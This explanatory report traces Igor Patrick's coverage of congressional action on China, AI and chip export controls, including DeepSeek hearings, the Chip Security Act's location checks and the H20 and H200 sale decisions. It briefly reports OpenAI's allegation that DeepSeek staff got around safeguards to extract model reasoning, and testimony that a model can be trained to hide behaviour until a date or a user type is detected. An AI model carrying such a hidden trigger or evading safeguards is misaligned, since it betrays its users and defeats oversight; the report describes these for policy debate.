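# Igor Patrick's reporting on congressional action on China, AI and chips

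## Who is Igor Patrick, and what has he reported about Congress, China and AI?

Igor Patrick is a Brazilian journalist who specialises in China. He reports for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, and since 2020 he has also written about China for Folha de S.Paulo, one of Brazil's most widely circulated newspapers. He spent part of his time at SCMP in Washington, while the US Congress was looking for ways to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence (AI).

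Much of that effort concerns chips. Training and running an AI model takes a great deal of processing power, or compute, which comes from specialised processors such as those of the American company Nvidia. The United States tries to keep the most powerful of these chips, and the machines that make them, away from Chinese buyers. It does this through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost model that rivalled leading American ones, and members of Congress began to ask how it had managed this and whether the controls were working. Patrick covered one of the hearings that followed.

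### Training and career

Patrick first went to Beijing in 2014, on an exchange programme during his journalism degree at PUC Minas, a university in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. According to *A Brazilian bird's-eye view* (Porto, 2023), he returned to China in 2019 for a master's degree in China studies at Peking University, and in 2021 he enrolled in a second master's, in global affairs, at Tsinghua University. The profile appeared in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, and is admiring, but Patrick's other biographies list the same degrees.

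As a fellow of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Patrick studied how China's state media, including its magazines, look for audiences in Latin America. The project summary in the Wilson Center's *Igor Patrick* lists the methods that interested him, including influencers who post in local languages, advertising deals with content creators, content-sharing partnerships and the purchase of local media. The work led to a book, *Hearts & Minds, Votes & Contracts*.

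He has also criticized Brazilian coverage of China. At a meeting of Brazilian China scholars, he asked who was satisfied with it, and no one raised a hand. He told Porto that Brazilian outlets have few correspondents in China, so they reprint The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times or the Financial Times, "which all have their own agendas regarding China". He co-founded Observa China, a think tank that promotes debate about China in Portuguese and has run a free course for Brazilian journalists.

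Wikipedia's *Draft:Igor Patrick* dates Patrick's Wilson Center fellowship to 2022 to 2023 and the start of his work as SCMP's Washington correspondent to 2023. The draft is weak evidence, as an editor declined it in February 2025 because its references did not establish his notability. But Porto also places him in Washington in December 2023, and an SCMP article of April 2025 has the byline "Igor Patrick in Washington". The Inter-American Dialogue's *Igor Patrick*, an undated biography from a Washington think tank, instead calls him SCMP's correspondent in Latin America and places him in Rio de Janeiro.

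These accounts are consistent if he moved to Rio after April 2025. The Rio biography describes him as a former Wilson Center fellow, so it was written after his fellowship ended, and the other evidence places him in Washington from 2023 onwards. He therefore most likely works in Rio now, though the date of the move is uncertain.

Patrick has continued his Folha column through these changes. A May 2026 column, *Xi's Meetings with Trump and Putin Make China an Obligatory Stop* (Patrick, 2026), compared the receptions that China's leader gave the American and Russian presidents. That subject is closer to his usual coverage than Congress or chips. When the association of foreign correspondents in the United States (AFPC-USA) interviewed him in March 2024, its *Foreign Correspondents' Voice* introduced him as a reporter known for covering China and its implications for Latin America.

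### His reporting on Congress and Chinese AI

Only one article on Congress and Chinese AI or chips can be credited to Patrick with confidence. SCMP's archive may hold others, but one article is not enough to establish a pattern in his coverage.

Patrick's *US must boost AI funding to vie with China* (April 2025) reports on a House subcommittee hearing held on 8 April about China's advances in AI. The article focuses on the witnesses' warning that export controls alone will not keep the United States ahead. The subcommittee is part of the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, according to *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025), a trade-press account of the same hearing in Export Compliance Daily.

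SCMP has published many similar stories from Washington, so it is easy to credit Patrick with more than this. His colleague Robert Delaney wrote *China’s adoption of AI isn’t as great as Washington fears*, which covers a session at which analysts told lawmakers that Americans were overestimating China's ability to deploy AI. The Star in Malaysia ran a June 2025 SCMP report about a bill against Chinese AI in federal agencies as *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025), without a byline.

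Another SCMP correspondent in Washington, Bochen Han, covered congressional politics and technology policy, among other subjects, from 2022 to 2026, according to *Bochen Han*, a biography from the Committee of 100, a Chinese American leadership organisation. Because Han regularly covered Congress and Patrick specialised in other subjects, Patrick may well have written about congressional action on AI only occasionally.

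### A newspaper with a stake in the story

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, bought SCMP in 2016. Alibaba also develops the Qwen family of AI models, which requires AI chips, so it has money at stake when Congress debates what Chinese companies may buy or which Chinese models Americans may use. For example, the bill in the June 2025 report would stop federal agencies from buying or deploying AI developed in China, which appears to cover Alibaba's models as well as DeepSeek's. The text in The Star discusses DeepSeek at length but never mentions Alibaba.

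Besides their commercial concerns, critics of the purchase feared that a company answerable to the Chinese authorities might soften the coverage of a newspaper that had long reported on those authorities free from mainland censorship. American politicians often reason this way about Chinese companies in general. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, argued in a June 2026 statement on chip sales, published by the committee, that a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to the Communist Party's national security laws. Anyone who accepts that premise will find it hard to exempt SCMP, although Moolenaar was not talking about newspapers.

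Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, gave the company's published answer. The Wikipedia article *South China Morning Post* quotes him as saying that the fear "reflects a bias of its own", since it assumes that newspaper owners must hold certain views and that those who don't are unfit. He said that Western news organisations cover China through the lens of its being a communist state, and that "the world needs a plurality of views when it comes to China coverage".

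This is a fair reply to the complaint that SCMP might have an unwelcome point of view, but a much weaker one to the complaint about conflict of interest. A reader can welcome a wider range of views on China and still want to know whether SCMP's reporters are free to cover a bill that would hurt Alibaba's business.

Patrick's complaint that the big American and British papers have agendas of their own is similar to Tsai's. But his Wilson Center project treated the purchase of local media as one way China extends its influence in Latin America. He clearly knows the argument that ownership matters, though the parallel with SCMP is loose, because the project was about state media and SCMP's owner, Alibaba, is a private company.

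Two South China Morning Post (SCMP) headlines about US technology restrictions are not good evidence that the paper's owner influences its coverage. The headline of Patrick's April 2025 article plays down export controls, which suits the owner, a Chinese company that wants chips. But it reports what witnesses told Congress, and Adam Thierer, whom Patrick quotes on the limits of the controls, works for the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. SCMP's *US should tighten restrictions on China’s access to key technologies* gives prominence to the opposite advice, leading with witnesses who wanted broader and tougher rules.

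### What Congress can do about chips

The words "House hears" at the end of Patrick's headline refer to a hearing, at which some members of one subcommittee listened to invited experts and asked them questions. The House of Representatives, the larger of the two chambers of Congress, had not decided anything. A hearing puts testimony on the public record and may shape what members later propose, but it changes no law.

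Members also use hearings to speak to a wider audience. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the session that Patrick covered, one member greets visiting clergy from Michigan and criticises the administration before turning to DeepSeek. Reporters have to choose a story from hours of discussion, so two of them can cover the same hearing under different headlines.

Committees can also investigate and publish reports. Most of this work on China has come from the committee Moolenaar chairs, the House select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), usually called the House Select Committee on the CCP or the Select Committee on China. It dates from 2023, and Moolenaar took over as chairman in April 2024 from Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican. The ranking member, meaning the senior member from the minority party, was Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois until 2026,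 when Ro Khanna of California succeeded him, according to the Wikipedia article *United States House Select Committee on Strategic Competition*.

Eight days after the hearing in Patrick's article, the House Select Committee on China published an investigation of DeepSeek. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) announced the report along with a demand that Nvidia answer questions about DeepSeek's chips. Such a report presents the committee's allegations and the evidence for them, but it is not a court finding and has no legal force of its own.

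Letters are quicker and narrower. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, about Nvidia's technical support for DeepSeek. Other letters go to bodies unconnected to chips. According to the committee's website, in autumn 2026 Moolenaar urged the University of New Haven to end a partnership with a Chinese university, and he and Khanna asked the Air Force for a briefing on changes at an institute that studies China's aerospace programme. Recipients can decline to answer unless the committee issues a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most letters rely on publicity and the recipient's wish to stay on good terms with Congress.

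The Select Committee can investigate and recommend, but the House gave it no jurisdiction over legislation, so it cannot amend a bill or vote to send it to the full House. Standing committees, which are permanent and have defined subject areas, do that work, and the Foreign Affairs Committee is the main one for export controls in the House. Roll Call's *China committee eyes supply chain, biotech as Moolenaar takes helm* (2024) reported that when Moolenaar became chairman, Krishnamoorthi acknowledged that other committees would have to take up the measures the Select Committee was promoting.

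Members of the House Select Committee on China can still introduce bills, like any member of Congress, and they use the committee's hearings to draw attention to them. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the committee's official transcript of a hearing on AI, shows that Moolenaar opened the session on 25 June 2025 and Krishnamoorthi attended. The same day, the two men introduced the bill against Chinese AI in federal agencies, and a Republican and a Democrat introduced a matching version in the Senate.

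The DeepSeek investigation shows how long it can take for a report to lead to a law. The Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, responded directly to concerns in the Select Committee's April 2025 report. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Press Releases*, more than eleven months after the report. To become law after committee approval, a bill must still pass the House and the Senate in identical form, then get the president's signature or enough votes in both chambers to override his veto.

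The Select Committee must deliver its findings, policy recommendations and legislative proposals to the House and the standing committees by 31 December 2026, according to Legis1, a legislative news service.

### Who carries out the controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 leaves decisions about which chips may go to which buyers largely to the executive branch, not Congress. The work falls mainly to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, which is why a letter about Nvidia and DeepSeek goes to the commerce secretary. BIS writes the technical definitions that determine which chips need a licence, handles exporters' applications in consultation with other departments, keeps a list of foreign companies that face extra restrictions, and investigates violations.

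The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes semiconductors as fundamental to most industrial and national security activities. The controls hold back an industry that Beijing had already set out to build. The briefing traces China's present ambitions to a 2014 policy that aimed for a world-leading semiconductor industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030.

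Existing law is broad enough that an administration can tighten the controls without waiting for Congress. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made this point at the hearing that Patrick covered, saying that officials who want new export controls "generally have legal means to do it", according to Export Compliance Daily. The Trump administration did this in June 2026, when it blocked sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China.

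In a statement welcoming the decision, Moolenaar also promoted his own bill, the SCALE Act, which he said would create a clear standard for the controls. He had a practical reason to want both, since an administration can use regulation to loosen controls that it or its predecessor tightened that way, but a standard written into law stays in force until Congress changes it.

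## How does he report lawmakers' scrutiny of Chinese AI firms?

In his April 2025 article on the House science subcommittee hearing "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", Patrick treats the session mainly as a debate over what the United States should do for its own AI industry. Members asked about privacy, censorship and where the Chinese company got its chips, but Patrick opens with the witnesses' doubts about export controls and their advice that Washington spend more. He then reports their warning that China's ability to build leading systems at a fraction of American costs could shift the balance of technological and economic power.

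### What the witnesses wanted

None of the four witnesses argued that export controls would be enough by themselves, so that part of Patrick's opening is a fair account of the hearing. But they disagreed about how much the controls achieve and whether more public money is the answer.

*Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich* (2025) made the clearest case for funding. Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, asked Congress to fully fund the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives universities, startups and small businesses access to compute, data and models. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025) also supported federal research money, including prizes for open models and a large programme to work out how AI models reach their outputs. But Fist, who works at the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, called export controls "the main — and perhaps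 only — obstacle" to China catching up.

Gregory Allen wanted money too, chiefly for BIS, the agency that enforces the controls. In *DeepSeek*, he blamed the controls' weak start on poor design. The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia blew fuses on finished chips to slow that exchange without reducing their processing power, so it could sell them to China legally. Officials had expected such a redesign to take years, and they needed a year to close the loophole. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in that time exceeded $9 billion.

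The first witness Patrick quotes is Adam Thierer, who said that the controls "do not solve the underlying problem". Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, also dismissed "costly and poorly targeted industrial policy gimmicks". His eight recommendations include open-source AI, more energy, skilled immigration and a pause on state AI laws, but not more research funding. When the science committee's chairman asked whether investment or permissive regulation mattered more, Thierer said that both were necessary but that permissive rules drive investment, according to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* (2025). His testimony supports Patrick's point about controls but gives little support to the point about funding.

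Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the science committee, made the statement closest to Patrick's headline when she called targeted controls necessary but insufficient and asked for more support for science. TechTarget's *Policymakers weigh U.S.-China AI competition after DeepSeek* reports that her argument was partly an attack on the Trump administration, whose cuts to science agencies she described as "actively sabotaging our leadership". The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, preferred free-market policies and fewer government barriers, so the parties disagreed about the additional funding that experts recommended.

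Other outlets emphasised different parts of the same hearing. CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI* led with Allen and Fist's defence of the controls. Bloomberg Law's *China's AI Rise Flagged as Risk as US Lacks a Federal Framework* (2025) put the absence of a national AI law in its headline, while The Washington Times (2025) concentrated on Americans' personal data. The testimony supports each emphasis, but each story would have given readers a different idea of what witnesses had told Congress to do.

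The claim that China builds AI at "a fraction of the cost" needs qualifying. DeepSeek said training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. Allen pointed out that this excludes the hundreds of experiments before the final training run, so it is not comparable with the hundreds of millions that American companies spend on development. Fist estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier. He considered this close to the normal trend, since the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year. On his own figures, though, eight months of that trend would cut costs by a factor of only about two and a half. DeepSeek had made a real advance in efficiency, but a much smaller one than the $5.6 million figure suggests.

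### The case against DeepSeek

The House Select Committee on China made four main charges against DeepSeek in its report of 16 April 2025, and the evidence for them is uneven. Claims Journal reported that DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so the company's side has to come from its own policies and technical papers.

The committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China. The company largely concedes this in its privacy policy, and Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the state. The committee also relied on Feroot Security, a cybersecurity company that found links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company banned from operating in the United States, in DeepSeek's login page. But the committee acknowledged that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed", and it cited no case of Chinese authorities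 obtaining an American user's chats.

By June, Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, was telling colleagues that the data went "straight into the hands of the CCP". Thierer had been more careful in April, telling the science subcommittee that the threat was real but researchers still needed to establish how much data such apps collect. Krishnamoorthi's charge also applies mainly to DeepSeek's app and website. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines without sending conversations to the company.

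The House Select Committee on China took its censorship figure from Promptfoo, a company that tests AI models. Promptfoo asked DeepSeek's model about subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, and the model refused or altered its answer in 85% of cases. The committee's press release, however, said that more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses "are manipulated", without limiting the claim to those subjects. The charge of censorship is still strong, because Fist confirmed at the April hearing that the model suppressed politically sensitive information, and Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

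The distillation charge is harder to check. Distillation, a common technique, means training one AI model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used it openly to make smaller versions of its own R1 model. The committee concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" done the same with American models, using dozens of accounts under false names. The committee's main named source is a letter in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said DeepSeek employees had got around safeguards to extract its models' reasoning.

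OpenAI is well placed to know how people use its accounts, but it also competes with DeepSeek. The committee kept the letter on file and did not print the evidence behind it. Other experts consider the claim difficult to prove, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee also called the distillation "unlawful", but the rule it quoted was OpenAI's terms of use, and breaking a company's terms is not automatically a crime.

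The last charge concerns chips. The committee's figure of at least 60,000 Nvidia chips is an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm that relied on anonymous industry sources. The committee said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted". That word matters, because Chinese companies could legally buy most of these types at some point:

| Nvidia chip | Estimated number | When companies could sell it to China without a licence |
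|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, would by themselves suggest a breach of the controls. The estimate does not show when DeepSeek or its parent company acquired the other chips.

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to its technical paper. Allen found this plausible, because many of the model's design choices make sense only for chips that exchange data slowly. He added that DeepSeek could also have H100s elsewhere in its data centres, and that it would have an obvious reason not to admit it.

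The committee also cited a case in Singapore, where it said authorities had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The headlines in its footnotes are less definite. In one, a Singaporean minister said servers in a fraud case "may contain Nvidia chips". Nvidia replied that it follows the US government's directions "to the letter", and that products billed to Singapore go to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not China. The committee's data show that Nvidia books a large share of its sales in Singapore but ships few chips there. This is consistent with Nvidia's explanation, but also with smuggling through a third country.

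### From DeepSeek to its American partners and users

Nine months later, in January 2026, Moolenaar wrote to the commerce secretary that documents from the committee's inquiry showed "extensive technical support" from Nvidia to DeepSeek. He said this support helped DeepSeek reach the frontier of AI, and that the Chinese military then adopted DeepSeek's models. He also quoted Nvidia's stated purpose, which was to promote the AI ecosystem and improve its own products.

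*Moolenaar* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's announcement of the letter, does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law by giving this help. Military use of DeepSeek's models is also weak evidence about anyone's intentions, since the Chinese military can download open-weight models as easily as anyone else. Fist's testimony cites a Reuters report that Chinese researchers had built a military AI model on Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

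The letter also restates the 2025 findings with more confidence than the committee had at the time. In April 2025 the committee said that DeepSeek's model "appears" to run on advanced Nvidia chips and that distillation was "highly likely". In January 2026 Moolenaar wrote that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property" and "runs on" restricted chips, citing the earlier report. Documents about Nvidia's technical support may well strengthen the case that it worked closely with DeepSeek, but they do not establish who distilled which models.

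In March 2026 a House Homeland Security subcommittee widened the scrutiny to robots, with a hearing on DeepSeek and the Chinese robot maker Unitree. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks from PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026) lists as witnesses executives from Scale AI, an American AI company, and Boston Dynamics, a robot maker. They know the technology well but would also gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals.

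In his January letter Moolenaar also asked for tighter restrictions on Chinese AI models, because of the risks of using products from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent in the United States. Unlike a user of DeepSeek's app, an American company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers need not send any data to China, so the danger would have to lie in the model itself. Fist had said in April 2025 that a developer can train a model to behave normally until a certain date, or until it detects that an American organisation is using it, and that there is no good way to find the hidden behaviour. He presented this as a possibility, not as something researchers had found in DeepSeek's models. He also predicted that early choices would be hard to reverse, because large organisations take so long to approve new software.

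### Cold War language and its critics

Moolenaar opened the Select Committee's June 2025 AI hearing by saying that the country was in "a new Cold War", with AI at its centre. In April 2026 he told another hearing that China would "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot". This language matters for policy because, if leadership in AI decides the balance of power between states, selling a chip or installing a chatbot is a security decision, and whoever wants to trade has to justify it.

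But the slogan about buying and stealing combines two different problems. The investigation that the House Select Committee on China published the same day, announced in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), covers smuggling and fraud, but also large, lawful purchases of AI chips. If those purchases were a mistake, the fault is in American rules, which Congress and the administration can change.

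People also disagree about how far ahead the United States is. The committee's DeepSeek report begins with a remark by an unnamed American AI executive, who put the lead at about three months. The same month, Fist estimated that DeepSeek's models were eight months behind. A shorter lead makes the Cold War comparison more persuasive, so it is a pity that the committee chose an anonymous remark over an estimate that readers could check.

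Some witnesses objected to the idea of a race. Stoyanovich told the science subcommittee that a Cold War over AI would benefit no one, because people find other ways to build things "differently, cheaper, and better", according to NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued at an April 2026 hearing that developers have too little control over the AI they build and that, as things stand, "the winner of any AI race between the US and China is the AI". Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, took a middle position at the June 2025 hearing, where he said the United States should compete hard for commercial and military advantage but consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent.

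Other critics accepted that the United States was competing with China but said it was hurting its own chances. Krishnamoorthi told the June 2025 hearing that 70% of America's AI researchers were born or educated abroad, and warned against deporting them or defunding the agencies that pay for research. At the science subcommittee, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked about the roughly 300,000 Chinese citizens studying in the United States. Thierer answered that the country should encourage them to stay, as it had with talented Soviet scientists, and Issa agreed. A year later, the hearing at which Toner spoke led to a very different headline in the South China Morning Post, *US visa system ‘rolls out red carpet’ for Chinese spies* (2026). The two positions are compatible only if the government screens for particular risks rather than treating Chinese nationality as the risk.

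That problem surfaced in June 2026 at a Select Committee hearing on Chinese espionage and influence in American states and cities. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, made the security argument, writing in *Statement for the Record* (2026) that computer code could prove as important in war as artillery shells. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, replied that earlier periods of tension had ended with Asian Americans "treated as suspects in their own country". He asked for rules requiring investigators to have evidence before they open a case.

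Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, confronted another witness, the security entrepreneur Michael Lucci, over old social media posts that called for stripping naturalised Chinese Americans of their citizenship, Legis1 reported. Shedd's warning about espionage may be right, but the exchange made it hard to dismiss Yang's fear as hypothetical.

### Which of these stories are Patrick's

Patrick's colleague Lucy Quaggin covered the Select Committee's April 2026 hearing for SCMP from New York. Her story, *China willing to ‘buy’ or ‘steal’ US tech*, puts the accusations against Beijing first, but its opening sentence also includes the warning that American immigration and research policies could hold back innovation. The story about visas appeared in The Star without a byline. SCMP's story on the June 2026 espionage hearing has no confirmed author, so it does not count as Patrick's either.

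He would most naturally give his own opinion in his Folha column, but he is not known to have taken a position on the AI contest there.

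## What would the chip-tracking and export-enforcement bills do, and how does his reporting present them?

Patrick has no known article on these bills, but he has covered the smuggling that several of them target. His *Nvidia denies Latin America role in chip smuggling*, filed from Rio de Janeiro in mid-2026, reports that Marcio Aguiar, Nvidia's top executive for Latin America, denied that the region had been a route for smuggling restricted chips into China. Aguiar was responding to a May paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, which alleged that Chinese labs owed part of their recent progress to smuggled processors. Patrick includes both the accusation and the denial in his opening sentence. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs.

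Aguiar told the audience at a Rio technology conference that unfamiliar companies from countries where Nvidia has never done business sometimes ask to buy large quantities of chips. His staff ask what the chips are for and where the data centre is, and they refuse the sale if the answers are unsatisfactory. These questions would catch a careless smuggler, but one with a registered company, a real address and good paperwork could pass, and the staff cannot learn from them where the chips go after the sale.

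According to Patrick's article, Anthropic described three ways round the export controls: smuggling chips, renting them remotely in data centres outside China, and copying American models through distillation. Congress has a bill for each: the Chip Security Act for smuggling, the Remote Access Security Act for renting, and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act for copying. *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*, an April 2026 statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP, lists the third bill among other measures.

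### The Chip Security Act

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, Reuters (2025) reported. As introduced, the bill covers chips that BIS already controls because of their processing power, including Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell lines, and computers that contain them. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require each of these products to have a way of verifying its location before it is exported. The method must be feasible on the date of enactment, so the bill would not require Nvidia to redesign its chips within six months.

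The bill would also require a company with an export licence to tell BIS promptly if it had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. By itself, this requirement would be easy to meet, because a company that never checks on its chips will rarely have anything to report. Location verification would give the company information that it would have to report.

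### How a signal can show where a chip is

The method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip answered. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore 20 milliseconds after the server contacts it, the signal spent at most 10 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 2,000 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds.

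Delaying the reply only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look nearer, a smuggler would have to extract the secret key and use it on a machine close to the server, which is why the bill emphasizes tampering.

A slow reply is much harder to interpret than a fast one. A chip legally in Malaysia might take 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore because of a congested network or an indirect cable route, but a chip in Shenzhen could also take that long. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, or a second server nearer the declared location can run the test.

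Even the 20-millisecond reply does not rule out every part of China, because the southern tip of Hainan, an island province, is about 1,980 km from Singapore. The test gives a maximum distance, so its usefulness depends on having servers near where the chips are supposed to be.

### Security, cost and precision

Nvidia's main public objection, which it made in August 2025, is that building hidden controls into chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. This argument is strongest against a "kill switch", which disables a chip remotely. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, described a plan close to this in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), where he said he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

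The Chip Security Act's first requirement is narrower, because a chip can respond to a timing test without accepting outside commands or revealing what its owner is computing. But the bill as introduced also orders a study of further safeguards, including ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions, so Nvidia has some reason to worry about later requirements.

Tracking also has a commercial cost. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking. Buyers elsewhere might also prefer a supplier whose products do not report to a server. Someone would have to run those servers and investigate failed checks, and an honest customer could have to explain a failure caused by a poor connection.

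Foster replied that the technology already existed and that Nvidia's chips contained much of what it needed. By December 2025, Nvidia had strengthened his case by developing optional software that estimates a chip's location partly from signal delays. The cost of the basic check therefore looks manageable, but smugglers will not install the software if it is optional.

*US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling* reports that other supporters present the bill as consistent with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and quotes one of them, Moolenaar, as saying that China is "actively attempting to bypass export controls".

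The objection that location checks are imprecise is the easiest to answer, because export rules depend mostly on the country, and a rough location is often enough to identify it. The checks cannot establish who is using a chip, however. A Chinese company can rent processors in Malaysia over the internet while the chips stay where the exporter said they would be.

### The other bills

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to that kind of rental by letting the Commerce Department require a licence when a foreign customer uses controlled chips over the internet. The department issued its own rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, but a law would be harder for a later administration to undo.

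Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over individual chip sales. According to crypto.news, two committees would have 30 days to review licences for advanced AI chips going to China and five other countries, a process based on Congress's power to review arms sales. Bloomberg Government reported in *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) that the committee's version would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years.

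The ban is probably the stronger part. Under the arms-sale model, Congress stops a sale by passing a resolution that the president can veto, and it has never blocked an arms sale that way.

The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, names senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim and representative Michael Baumgartner as the bill's sponsors. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, Washington would claim authority over any equipment containing American technology, wherever it was made, The Next Web reported. One target is a type of lithography machine, used to print circuits on silicon, that the Dutch company ASML still sells to China. The threat might persuade the two allies to comply, but it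 would also mean penalising their trade to restrain China.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would have BIS reward people who report export violations. It is the least technical of the proposals and may be among the most useful, because a warehouse worker or accountant can know about a false invoice that no timing test would reveal. Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner are its Senate sponsors, according to IANS's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

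| Bill | What it would control | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards for informants | Passed the Senate, May 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Use of chips over the internet | Passed the House, January 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Chip-making machines | Approved by House Foreign Affairs, 22 April 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Location of exported chips | Approved by House Foreign Affairs, 26 March 2026 |
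| AI Overwatch Act | Individual chip sales | Approved by House Foreign Affairs, 21 January 2026 |

Press accounts differ on when the committee voted on the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Crypto.news dates both votes to 23 April, but Bloomberg Government reported the first in January and published *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) on 26 March, the day of the second. That same-day story is better evidence of the second vote's date than the Crypto.news account.

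The Super Micro Computer case in that headline helps explain the timing of the vote, which came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Lawmakers were reacting both to smuggling and to an administration that kept changing its mind about what Nvidia could legally sell.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with the export controls. The Commerce Department restricted the chip's sale to China in April 2025, then reversed course in July, when Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, according to S&P Global (2025).

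On 18 July the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected in a letter to the department, arguing that Chinese companies were combining H20s into supercomputers, which a separate rule forbids. About 4,550 of the chips would reach the legal threshold, and the committee said that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had almost certainly trained a model on a larger cluster. The committee inferred this from the size of the training job, which does not prove a violation. But the letter does show the weakness of judging chips one at a time, since a buyer can make up for a slower chip by using more of them.

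President Trump went further on 8 December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* noted that this would be the first time Chinese customers could buy an unmodified chip from the Hopper generation. Roy (2025) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry* that Moolenaar had asked the Commerce Department for a briefing by 15 January.

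BIS published the formal policy in January 2026, and the next day Trump imposed a 25% tariff on advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. The government collects its share through this tariff, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration taxed the chips on their way in. The arrangement also gives the government a financial interest in sales that its officials are supposed to license on security grounds.

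The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act about a week later. Opponents had already attacked the bill as an attempt to take power from the president. *Trump's decision to sell AI chips to China under pressure* (The Star, 2026), an SCMP report carried by the Malaysian paper, quotes the conservative activist Laura Loomer, who called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and complained that it gave Congress a veto. Mast replied that she was repeating Nvidia's lobbying points. Loomer's complaint about a veto is overstated if the president can veto Congress's objection. The report gives both sides but has no visible byline.

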